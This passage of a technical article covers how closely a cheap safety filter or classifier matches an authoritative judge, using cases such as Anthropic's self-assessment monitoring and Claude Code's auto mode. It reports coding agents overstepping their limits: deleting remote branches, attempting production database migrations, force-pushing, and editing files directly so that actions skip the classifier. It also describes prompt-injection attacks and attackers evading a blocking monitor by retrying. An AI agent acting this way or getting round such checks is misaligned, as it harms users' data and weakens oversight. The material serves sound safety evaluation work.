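When violations are rare, rank correlation over all items is almost useless. Suppose a filter ranks all 1,000 violations as the least suspicious items on the platform but otherwise keeps the authority's order. Its rank correlation is 0.994. A filter that ranks every violation above every harmless item, but orders each group at random, gets about 0.003. Rank correlation is more informative when computed on the violations alone, where it shows whether the filter would send the worst cases to reviewers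 first.

The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities. If the authority gives an item probability $p$ of being a violation and the filter gives it $q$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and the team averages this over all items. It is zero only if the probabilities are equal. KL divergence is useful in training because it falls as the filter's probability approaches the authority's, even if the verdict stays the same. As evidence about verdicts it can mislead. With a threshold of 0.5, an authority at 0.6 and a filter at 0.4 disagree, and the divergence is 0.08. An authority at 0.99 and a filter at 0.51 agree, and the divergence is 0.62.

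### Anthropic's self-assessment figures

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a fidelity figure from Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude assesses the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review and whether it refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results in memory.

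Anthropic used the labels of a stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, as the reference. On Claude Fable 5, with false positives held to 1%, self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations this classifier marks as possible harm and 94% of the high-priority cases among them. The miss rate is therefore 22% overall and 6% for high-priority cases. Reporting both the overall and high-priority figures is good practice because the overall figure alone would understate how well the method serves its main purpose.

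The Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) describes training in which Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. Across four sizes of model, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% to 96% at the same 1% false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, the method still caught nearly as many violations of the removed type.

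The percentages don't determine precision. If the stronger classifier flags one conversation in a thousand, about 7% of self-assessment's flags match the classifier's, and if it flags one in a hundred, about 44% do. The percentages also don't determine how many lower-priority cases self-assessment catches. If a fifth of the flagged conversations are high-priority, it catches 74% of the others, and if half are, it catches 62%.

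Harm that both models miss is a larger gap, and the 78% doesn't reflect it because it is a share of only what the stronger classifier flagged. If the classifier flags 1,000 conversations, all truly harmful, and both models miss another 250 harmful ones, self-assessment has caught 780 out of 1,250, or 62%. As 凤凰网 points out, Claude inherits its teacher's blind spots, so shared misses are likely if the teacher and the reference classifier have similar ones.

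The figures also come from conversations whose users didn't know about the check. Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background and does not use it to block replies. According to the same report, when Anthropic tried the method as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages triggered the block and try again.

### Fidelity in model extraction and distillation

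The distinction between fidelity and accuracy owes much to research on model extraction attacks, in which someone who can only query a company's model uses its answers to build a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that attackers may want different things from the copy. An attacker who wants to avoid paying for the service needs a copy that gives correct answers, while one looking for inputs that fool the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

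They defined the fidelity of a copy $\hat{O}$ to an original $O$ as

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[S(\hat{O}(x), O(x))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_F$ is a chosen distribution of inputs and $S$ is a chosen measure of similarity, in their experiments whether the two labels match. Accuracy replaces the original's answer with the correct one. Whenever the original makes errors, the two goals conflict. The definition also shows that a fidelity figure has no meaning until someone names the distribution. An attacker who plans to alter images slightly should measure fidelity on altered images, and the same goes for a filter that will face altered messages.

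The strictest goal Jagielski and colleagues set was functional equivalence, in which the copy and the original agree on every possible input. Sampling can't establish this in general, because they could construct small networks that give a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of inputs. With 256 possible values per input feature, a two-layer network 12 units wide can require on the order of four billion queries to extract. Even ordinary fidelity is hard to raise to 100%. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which a copy reached at most 93.4% fidelity, although the attacker had all the training data and settings.

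Building a filter from a large model's verdicts is closer to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students often match their teachers poorly. On an easy task, reading handwritten digits, a small student network with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images after training on enough examples. With a larger network and photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed far below 99%, even though the student again had the teacher's design and could in principle have copied it exactly.

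Giving the student more capacity made little difference, and the same problem appeared with other designs and when classifying film reviews by sentiment. Stanton and colleagues traced it mainly to optimisation. Training failed to find a student that matched the teacher even on the training data. A team whose filter disagrees with its judge should therefore check agreement on the training items first. If agreement is low there, collecting more labels may not help much.

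Stanton and colleagues also showed why raw agreement needs a control. If three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of items, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model learned nothing from the strongest, and the two agree because both are often right. To distinguish this from imitation, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way from a different teacher, then checked whether the first student matched its own teacher better than the second student matched that same teacher. A filter team could likewise train a second filter on another judge's labels. If both filters agree with the original authority equally well, the agreement comes from easy items and is little evidence that the first filter has learned how this authority treats hard ones.

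Later studies also find that students don't fully match their teachers, but differ on how much this matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always stayed below 100%, and that on small datasets, students gained more from distillation when they matched their teachers more closely. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between matching and performance in language models. However, it measured the similarity of the models' written reasoning, and two models can reach the same verdict while reasoning in different words.

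### When the filter is right and the authority wrong

In some of the photograph experiments, the student was more accurate than its teacher. A perfect copy would have had the same accuracy, so the student could do better only by failing to match the teacher. A filter can likewise improve on its authority, for instance when training averages out random errors in the judge's labels. Self-assessment may have done so too. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. A fidelity measure based on one of those methods would count such discoveries as false blocks.

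The way to tell improvements from errors is adjudication, in which someone better placed than the original authority, such as a panel of senior policy experts with more time and context, decides the disputed items. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one side is right about each of them. Where filter and authority agree, they are right or wrong together, so those items cancel out of the comparison. Writing $T$ for the correct verdict,

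$$P(F \neq T) - P(A \neq T) = P(F \neq A,\ A = T) - P(F \neq A,\ F = T).$$

Judging the cases where the filter and the policy disagree is enough to show which makes fewer errors. It doesn't show how many errors either makes, because it misses the errors they share.

Suppose experts review all 100 of the broad filter's false passes and a random 100 of its 9,990 false blocks. They agree with the authority on 90 of the false passes and 95 of the sampled false blocks. If the sample's proportions hold for all the false blocks, the filter was right on about 510 disputed items and the authority on about 9,580, so the filter makes far more errors. But about 500 of the false blocks are real violations that the authority missed. If the 900 items that both blocked are also real violations, the filter catches about 1,400 violations and the authority catches 990. Despite its poor precision and kappa,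 the filter is better than the authority at finding violations, though much worse at leaving harmless items alone. The estimate of 500 is rough, because 5 violations in a sample of 100 is compatible with a total anywhere from about 160 to 1,130.

Like the experts who check the reference verdicts, adjudicators should work blind and see some undisputed items too. They also need to know whether to apply the written policy or judge whether an item is truly harmful. Applying the policy will reveal the authority's mistakes in applying its own rules, while judging harm will also overturn verdicts that correctly followed a bad rule. The policy's owner should change a bad rule, because a filter that departs from the rules can't be relied on to do so only when they are bad.

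Correcting reference verdicts only on disputed items after adjudication can raise measured agreement but never lower it, because nobody re-examines the cases where the filter and the reference verdict were both wrong. In the example, disagreements fall from 10,090 to about 9,580 without any change to the filter. The corrected labels also favour this filter over any competing filter whose disagreements nobody has reviewed. It is safer to publish the figures before and after correction, and to adjudicate every competing filter's disagreements in the same way.

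### Identical verdicts and different outcomes

Two systems can give the same verdict every time and still produce different results. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an agent can hand control to a human mentor. The agent predicts the reward from each available action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward if that reward is above zero, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

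The agent is in one of two equally likely environments and can't tell which. In the first, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. An ideal predictor predicts an average reward of ½ for either action, and a tie-breaking rule makes its agent choose action 0. A learned predictor with a tiny error predicts 0.51 for action 1, so its agent chooses action 1. Neither agent defers, because the best prediction is well above zero in both cases. But in the first environment, the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails.

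In the second environment the result is reversed, so the two do equally well on average. But the example shows that matching override decisions doesn't guarantee matching safety in a particular situation. Shrinking the prediction error doesn't help, since any error in favour of action 1, however small, breaks the tie.

The cause is that the override decision depends only on whether the best prediction is above the threshold, while the outcome depends on which action has the best prediction. Suwandi also proves when the override decisions themselves must agree. Let $V$ be the ideal predictor's best expected return, $\theta$ the threshold, and $-L$ to $1$ the range of possible returns. The decisions agree whenever

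$$|V - \theta| > (L+1)b + \zeta,$$

where $b$ limits the error in the learned model's probabilities and $\zeta$ the error in planning. With $L = 1$, $b = 0.05$ and perfect planning, they agree whenever $V$ is more than 0.1 from the threshold. Raising the learned system's threshold by $(L+1)b$ guarantees that it defers whenever the ideal one would, at the price of some unnecessary deferrals. None of this constrains what the agent does when it doesn't defer.

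How much this matters for a filter depends on what else changes when the filter replaces the authority. If the same agent proposes the actions, gets the same verdict on each and sees the same response after a block, the outcomes should match too, apart from chance. Suwandi's example doesn't meet that condition because the learned predictor also chooses the actions. Real replacements often break it less obviously, by changing the feedback the agent gets. A person approving actions might say "yes, but back up the files first", and a reasoning model can explain which rule an action broke so that the agent corrects its plan. A filter that returns only "blocked" may leave the agent to look for another way to reach the same goal.

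Real filters do not match the authority on every item. After a filter wrongly approves one action, the agent may be in a situation that the authority would never have allowed, and a test set built from the authority's own sessions contains nothing like what follows. A team replacing an approver of actions should therefore also run complete tasks under both the filter and the authority, and compare how often the tasks end in harm.

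## Deciding how much disagreement is acceptable

A 5% miss rate can be excellent for one filter and dangerously high for another, because the damage from a miss depends on what happens after filtering.

If the filter's decision is final, the miss rate and the false-block rate both need a limit. If the filter is a first stage that escalates the requests it blocks to the authority, only the limit on misses has to be strict, because a false block just adds one more call.

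Some filters, like Anthropic's self-assessment, only write to a log, so how much a miss matters depends on what someone would have done with the log entry, such as closing an account. These filters can often have a fairly high miss rate and still be useful. A filter that missed half of all violations at random would still catch at least one of ten violations from the same account 99.9% of the time. But real misses aren't random, and a user who finds a wording the filter misses will probably use it again.

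### The cost rule

For a sole gate, the required level follows from comparing costs. Suppose a platform now sends every item to the authority and accepts its verdicts as correct. Replacing the authority with a filter saves $s$ dollars per item, after paying for the filter. Let a false pass cost $C_m$ and a false block $C_b$, and write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-block rate, as before. The filter then passes a violation on a share $\pi r$ of all items and blocks a harmless one on a share $(1-\pi)f$. Replacement is worthwhile if

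$$\pi r\,C_m + (1-\pi) f\,C_b \le s.$$

Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 items, of which 100 (0.01%) are violations. A filter with a 5% miss rate passes 5 of them. If it also blocks 0.1% of the harmless items, that is about 1,000 false blocks, which cost $1,000 at $1 each. Replacing the authority with the filter saves $0.01 per item, or $10,000 in total. If each miss costs $1,000, the errors cost $5,000 + $1,000 = $6,000, and the platform should replace the authority. If each miss costs $10,000, the errors cost $51,000, and it shouldn't. The filter disagrees with the authority on about 0.1% of items in both cases, so the platform can't decide from the disagreement rate alone.

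Solving for the miss rate gives the level the filter has to reach:

$$r \le \frac{s - (1-\pi) f\,C_b}{\pi\,C_m}.$$

In the example, the limit is 9% when a miss costs $1,000, 0.9% when it costs $10,000, and 0.009% when it costs $1,000,000. The limit also depends on the base rate. If violations became ten times as common during a phishing campaign, the filter that was acceptable at $1,000 per miss would no longer be acceptable, because its misses would cost $50,000 while it still saved only $10,000.

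Escalation makes the requirement much easier to meet. If a call to the authority costs about a cent, 100,000 needless escalations cost as much as the 1,000 false blocks. The team could therefore lower the threshold until the filter flags a tenth of all traffic, which might well bring the miss rate below 0.9%.

### Fixed ceilings

Some people reject this calculation for requests that could lead to catastrophic harm, such as those seeking help with building a biological weapon. They want a fixed limit instead, such as letting the filter miss at most one such request in 10,000, however much money a laxer filter would save.

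Critics of the cost rule mainly argue that nobody can put a credible price on a miss that causes an irreversible loss. One analyst might say a billion dollars and another a trillion, and the allowed miss rate would differ a thousandfold. Someone who wants the filter approved can choose the lower figure. The rule also lets savings on enough ordinary items offset an irreversible loss, and the company that keeps the savings usually isn't the one that suffers the loss.

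Any ceiling above zero on the miss rate also implies a price per miss. Suppose a platform receives 100 requests a year that could lead to catastrophe, and reducing the miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 costs $1 million a year. That prevents 0.09 misses a year, so the ceiling implies paying about $11 million per miss prevented. If that seems too little to prevent a catastrophe, the ceiling is too loose. A ceiling can also do harm if it rules out a filter that would miss less than the existing policy, since the worse of the two then stays in place.

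The reply seems right about the arithmetic, but ceilings have a practical advantage. If the organisation sets one before anyone knows how much the filter would save, it is harder to argue away later. A reasonable compromise is to cap the expected number of catastrophic misses per year, check what price the cap implies, and use the cost rule for everything else. Capping the number is better than capping the rate, because a platform with 10,000 such requests a year would expect one miss a year even at a rate of one in 10,000.

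### Errors of two stages together

Many systems put a fast classifier in front of a slower one and block an item only when both flag it. The first stage passes a share $m_1$ of the violations. The remaining $1-m_1$ reach the second stage, which passes a share $m_2$ of those. The total miss rate is therefore

$$m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

Both stages also have to flag a harmless item before the system blocks it. If the first stage flags a share $f_1$ of harmless items and the second confirms a share $f_2$ of those, the false-block rate is $f_1 f_2$. With $m_1 = 2\%$, $m_2 = 5\%$, $f_1 = 10\%$ and $f_2 = 3\%$, false blocks fall from 10% to 0.3% and misses rise from 2% to 6.9%.

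Escalation therefore removes false blocks and adds misses. If the second stage is the authority itself, escalation adds no misses relative to the authority, because $m_2$ is zero by definition. Even a perfect second stage can't bring the total below $m_1$. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also escalates from a first stage that uses little compute, while the Gemini probe cascade follows a different formula because its probe classifies clear violations without escalating them.

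In the formula, $m_2$ is the second stage's miss rate on violations that the first stage flagged. If a team instead tests the second stage on all violations and finds a miss rate of 5%, the total miss rate is between 5%, if the second stage misses everything the first one does, and 7%, if their misses never overlap.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of such a system. Its programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that many stopped paying close attention over time. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes a lot of configuring, or by turning off all the checks. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches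 of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to run migrations on a production database. Both agents were trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a language model with a written policy of more than twenty rules about what to block. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because version control makes the edits reviewable. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, a second stage gets the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and auto mode blocks the action only if the second stage also flags it.

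The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Including both worsened performance on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed even fewer of these actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

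When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives a refusal and usually finds another way, so a false block typically leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also has checks that only warn, such as a probe that scans tool results for hostile instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious.

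The table gives Anthropic's results, with the last column worked out from the two-stage formulas.

| | Stage one | Both stages | Implied rate for stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's employees. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The 17% is 9 misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The figure may be an average over several runs.

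On 10,000 calls, the second stage removes about 810 false blocks. If one of those calls is dangerous, the second stage also adds about 0.1 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about 7,800 false blocks. At five cents per retry, that limit is $390, far less than the cost of losing a production database. By that calculation, Anthropic should have kept only the first stage.

But false blocks also add up within a session. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 checked calls, and the user would go back to clicking through prompts or might turn off the checks. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 calls. The estimated harm of a false block has to include its share of that outcome, which is much harder to estimate than the harm of a retry.

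In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as consent to force-push (overwrite the shared history of a repository), which the user hadn't mentioned. A classifier better at detecting danger would still make this mistake.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, which the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. This removes mistakes about consent, but the classifier still has to recognise the actions. Users can also write deny rules, which block matching commands in every mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends these rules for a hard guarantee, because a boundary stated in conversation can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. Vorwerck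 (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, deny recursive deletes outright. Deny rules are the closest thing here to a fixed limit, but they work only for actions that someone can name in advance.

### Auto mode against manual approval

Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the comparison. It is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all the checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, offered the feature as a research preview for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and still recommended using it in isolated environments.

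By August Anthropic was making the stronger claim that auto mode is at least as safe as the way people actually use the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argued this and announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in general since version 2.1.283.

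The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

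Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also refused a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (5%), where their help was most needed, than of those it blocked (15%).

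The experiment probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands, since the testers weren't risking their own codebases. It may also overstate how well the classifier does, because a clearly dangerous command in an unrelated task is easier to recognise than an overeager action that nearly fits the request, though the classifier's 89% isn't far above the 83% of real overeager actions that auto mode caught. Even so, these differences can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

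The second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

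This is weaker evidence, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions there were or how often the pipeline flagged each kind. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. About 6 manual sessions and 7 automatic ones would then contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. If many people do the same, more of the work that could cause serious harm happens in manual sessions.

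Outside tests have been less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up old jobs without saying which ones. Of 142 unsafe actions, 115 (81%) went through. The two-stage formula also gives this figure if the exemption for file edits counts as the first stage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the project's files directly, and 51 of the unsafe actions (36%) never reached the classifier for that reason. The classifier allowed 64 of the other 91 (70%), and $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.70 \approx 0.81$. Ji and colleagues stress that this result can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

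In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode beats asking people to approve everything, but would like more independent confirmation and prefers to limit what agents can reach. The main concern is hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads. In Willison's example, a third-party package's instructions lead the agent to run a second package, which looks innocent but steals data. Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent that.

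In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by hiding harmful code inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. The harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks under auto mode and 71.6% with no approval at all. On a broader set of risky tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Anthropic's own model might do better, but it couldn't judge code that it doesn't receive either.

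Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first, has a language model check what changed, and undoes the command if the model flags a problem. It reduced harm to 7.8% on the hidden-code tasks and 6.7% on the broader set, at an API cost of about two cents per task. Under the cost rule, if one task in 1,000 were as risky as those in the broader set, checking 1,000 tasks would cost $19 and prevent 0.13 harmful outcomes, or about $146 per harmful outcome prevented.

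### A rule for an authority that makes mistakes

The cost rule assumed that the authority is always right. If it isn't, only the additional errors count against the filter. Let $r_F$ and $f_F$ be the filter's miss and false-block rates and $r_A$ and $f_A$ the authority's, all measured against the correct verdict. Replacement is then worthwhile if

$$\pi (r_F - r_A)\,C_m + (1-\pi)(f_F - f_A)\,C_b \le s.$$

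If the testers are the authority, $r_F - r_A$ is 11% minus 86%, or −75 percentage points. This makes the first term negative, so auto mode would be worth having even if it saved no time, provided its false blocks aren't too disruptive.

The result changes if the reviewer is careful, missing only 5% of dangerous commands and spending ten seconds on each prompt, which costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour. Auto mode misses 17%, or 12 percentage points more. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, auto mode is worthwhile as long as a miss costs less than about $14,000, ignoring the few false blocks. That condition holds for ordinary work on a project under version control, but not for production infrastructure, where Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves. Kunsman described much the same calculation to Vorwerck, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake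 would be.

### What users click and what they intend

How much disagreement is acceptable depends on what counts as the correct verdict. Users' clicks are a poor standard, because users now approve 97% of permission prompts and a filter that approved everything would agree with 97% of their clicks. In the experiment with the testers, auto mode gave the same verdict as the people it would replace on only 247 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 23%. Judged by agreement with clicks, it would be a terrible filter, although in most of the disagreements it blocked something dangerous.

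A click is weak evidence of what someone wants. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing code written by agents and found that 65% of those whose approval rate changed noticeably came to approve more.

Prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Users who approve fewer actions by hand don't always care less about what the agent does. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

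So errors should be counted against what users intend, and clicks are useful mainly for estimating how many errors the existing arrangement makes. But users often don't state what they intend. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 143 actions that three coding agents proposed outside the permitted scope, on the same ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information could only have guessed at it. For instance, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits.

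When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's checker went from missing 16 of 24 out-of-scope actions to missing 2, and its false-block rate fell from 42% to 2%. The checkers of two other products also improved on both measures. Using a stronger model did not have this effect. In Claude Code, it reduced misses only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block, so false blocks also rose sharply. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but real users' instructions are rarely complete.

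When a filter replaces a person, getting the person to state the rule may reduce disagreement more than improving the filter. Plans are a promising place to do this. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. It is also better to collect reference verdicts after the session than at the prompt, by showing users a random sample of actions and what each one changed, and asking whether they would have wanted each action. A random sample would include harmful actions that nobody had noticed, which Anthropic's set of 52 could not include.

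## Bounding disagreement from labelled samples

Suppose a team wants to show that its filter misses fewer than 1% of violations, and the filter catches all 100 violations in a test. A filter with a true miss rate of 2% would also catch all 100 about 13% of the time, so this result is not strong evidence for the claim. The team needs a result that would be unlikely if the true miss rate were 1% or more.

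### The exact binomial bound

If the true miss rate is $r$ and the team tests the filter on $n$ randomly chosen violations, the number of misses $K$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(K \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} r^i (1-r)^{n-i}.$$

If the team observes $k$ misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the largest $r$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer misses is at least 5%.

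With no misses, the sum reduces to $(1-r)^n$, so the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This is close to $3/n$, an approximation called the rule of three. If the filter catches all of 299 violations, the sample supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Supporting the same claim takes 473 violations if the filter misses one, and 628 if it misses two. Some people want a ceiling of one miss in 10,000 for requests that could lead to catastrophe. Supporting that ceiling takes about 30,000 such requests without a miss, and few companies are likely to have that many real examples.

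The same calculation gives a two-sided interval. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so the exact 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from 8.2% to 30.3%. If the true rate were 8.2%, nine or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30.3%, nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Wilson's interval, a common approximation, runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. Anthropic would need about 600 such actions to estimate the rate to within three percentage points.

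The arithmetic is exact, but its assumptions are easy to break. The reference verdicts must be right, and the test violations must be a random sample of those the filter will receive. If the team wrote the test violations itself, the bound applies only to violations like those.

The violations must also be independent. Suppose a test set of 300 scam messages consists of 30 templates, each reworded ten times, and the filter treats all versions of a template alike. The team then has only 30 separate tests, and catching all 300 messages supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%, not 1%. Several harmful chunks from one conversation cause the same problem. The simplest remedy is to keep one item per template or conversation. *CORA* (2026), which presents a method for screening the actions of AI agents that operate phone apps, keeps each agent session whole when dividing up its data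 and recommends doing so wherever the data allow it.

Finally, the team has to choose the filter and its threshold before it looks at the test results. Anthropic tuned the first stage of auto mode's classifier for high recall on the same overeager actions it used to measure the miss rate, so the reported 6.6% is probably too low for new actions. The effect can be large. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 100 violations, and each version has a true miss rate of 4%. If their errors are independent, there is a 29% chance that at least one version catches all 100. The team would then claim 95% confidence that this version misses fewer than 3% of violations.

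The best remedy is to test the chosen version on a fresh test set. The team can also divide the 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, but the chosen version must then catch 597 violations without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%, about twice as many as before.

### Where to spend the labels

Finding 299 violations is usually harder than testing the filter on them. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample needs about 299,000 items to include that many. Labelling the sample would take experts about 2,500 hours at 30 seconds per item.

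The team has to sample passed traffic separately from blocked traffic. Violations are much more common in blocked traffic, but labelling it can't reveal any that the filter missed.

A team can bound disagreement with fewer labels by stratifying, or dividing the items into groups and sampling each group at its own rate. Suppose a filter has processed 1,000,000 items and escalated 10,000 of them to the authority, which found 900 violations. The filter passed the other 990,000, and the team can label 10,000 of those. It divides the passed items into two groups by filter score and labels 5,000 from each.

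| Filter score | Items passed | Labelled | Violations found | Items per label | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 190 | 0 |

Each violation in the sample counts for as many items as its label represents. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the team samples item $i$, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \in \text{sampled violations}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

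This gives 80 misses and an estimated miss rate of $80/(900+80) = 8.2\%$. A uniform sample of 10,000 passed items would probably have found only about one miss. Each miss found would have counted as 99 misses, so the estimate could easily have been 0, 99 or 198.

Stratifying by the filter's own score makes the estimate much better, but not the guarantee. By the rule of three, finding no violations among 5,000 low-scoring items is compatible with up to 570 violations in that group. Together with the estimated 80, that would make the miss rate 42%. To show that the low-scoring group contains at most 9 misses, about 1% of the known violations, the team would have to label about 317,000 of its items, no fewer than uniform sampling would require. Stratifying puts labels where the filter is nearly undecided, so violations it scores as harmless can go undetected in a very large group that the team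 has barely sampled.

A score from a different model helps more, because a violation that one model scores as harmless may get a high risk score from another. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Pinterest to sample posts with a probability that rises with both the number of views and a risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection, then weight each label by the inverse of the post's sampling probability. Across three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. They measure how many views go to violating posts, but the same method would count false passes if the sample came from passed traffic.

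Relying too heavily on the risk score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before sampling. Using the score itself narrowed the 95% interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone. Using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few posts that were unlikely to be sampled carried very large weights. When they made the risk score less accurate, the estimate stayed almost unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

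Meta likewise samples more heavily in the parts of its platforms where people see more violations, but says that rare kinds of violation still require very large samples.

### Correcting a judge's labels with expert ones

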